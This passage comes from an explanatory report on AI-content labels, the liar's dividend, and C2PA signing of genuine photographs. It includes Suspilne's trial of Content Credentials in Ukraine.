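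The wording of a label can also mislead. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that a generic "AI-generated" label often gives too little information and leads people to misunderstand how the content was made. It recommends labels that reflect how much AI was involved. The generic label could appear on B, which is entirely invented, on C, which hides a person, and on a copy of A that someone had only sharpened. A label such as "AI removed part of this picture" would be much more useful on C.

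Some viewers never see the label. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, while the others appeared only in the post's description. Creators supply roughly 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, but they have a reason not to add them, since studies have found that labelled content can attract less engagement.

### Dismissing real pictures as fake

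Photograph A might embarrass an official who promised that Mill Street would never flood again. The official could call it AI-generated and hope to benefit from the liar's dividend, the advantage that realistic fakes give to people who deny real evidence. CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster, mentions this danger when explaining why it signs its material (Armstrong 2025, in *Building Trust in the AI Era*). This argument holds only if such denials work and a signature makes them less effective.

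Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the first assumption in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called a report misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

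The liar's dividend is therefore real, but at the time of those experiments it was smaller for visual evidence than many people feared. It may have grown since, because anyone can now generate a realistic video and viewers know it. The experiments measured support for politicians, so they can't show whether a court or an insurer would accept the same excuse.

Researchers have tested the second assumption much less. A valid camera signature gives a journalist a concrete answer to an official who says A came from an image generator. The official would then have to claim that somebody had compromised the camera or photographed a screen, which is less plausible for an ordinary picture of a flood. But Feng's results suggest that many viewers won't understand what the signature proves.

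Signatures could also give officials a new excuse to dismiss genuine photographs. If audiences come to expect a record, an official can point out that a passer-by's photograph doesn't have one. The World Privacy Forum observes that missing C2PA data can reduce trust in a picture. People with old phones, and people who removed the record for their own safety, would then find it harder to be believed. Journalists can reply that most genuine photographs still have no record, but this reply will weaken as more cameras sign their photographs.

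According to Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, RAND published commentary in 2025 that warned against overpromising what provenance systems can do for security. For the same reason, a broadcaster that tells its audience to look for a signature should also say that many real photographs don't have one.

### Suspilne signs its own photographs

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has begun testing Content Credentials on its own photographs on its website. In wartime it has to compete with fabricated images, and it may also have to defend genuine ones. Readers can click a "cr" mark to see a picture's origin and editing history. Suspilne plans to add audio and video later.

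The BBC's international charity, BBC Media Action, paid for two professional cameras that support C2PA, and the BBC's research department helped with the project, according to CEETV's *BBC* (2026). The certificate issuer SSL.com donated one kind of certificate for signing information about a file's origin and edits, and another that identifies Suspilne as the publisher.

The publisher's certificate is probably the more important of the two. A forger can copy Suspilne's logo onto picture B in seconds, but can't sign the picture as Suspilne without the broadcaster's key. Two cameras can't take all the pictures that a national broadcaster with a network of local channels needs, so the signed history of most pictures will presumably begin in the newsroom, as it did with the BBC's clip from Haiti.

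Viktoriia Murovana, a senior producer at Suspilne, said its original content "can be quickly distinguished from synthetic content". A reader who finds Suspilne's valid signature on a picture can be fairly confident that Suspilne published it, but a picture without the signature could be a fake, another agency's photograph or a Suspilne photograph that lost its record on social media.

BBC Media Action also says the project helps with compliance with the EU's AI Act. But the marking duty in Article 50 applies to AI output, so it doesn't require a broadcaster to sign real photographs. Suspilne's better reason for signing them is that it wants readers to be able to check its work.

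小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, argues that C2PA's purpose has changed in the same direction, from exposing fakes, as people once hoped it would, to signing what is genuine. 小寺 advises newsrooms to measure how many credentials survive their workflow. A broadcaster could do this in an afternoon by sending a hundred signed photographs through its editing and publishing systems and counting how many still have a valid record on the website.
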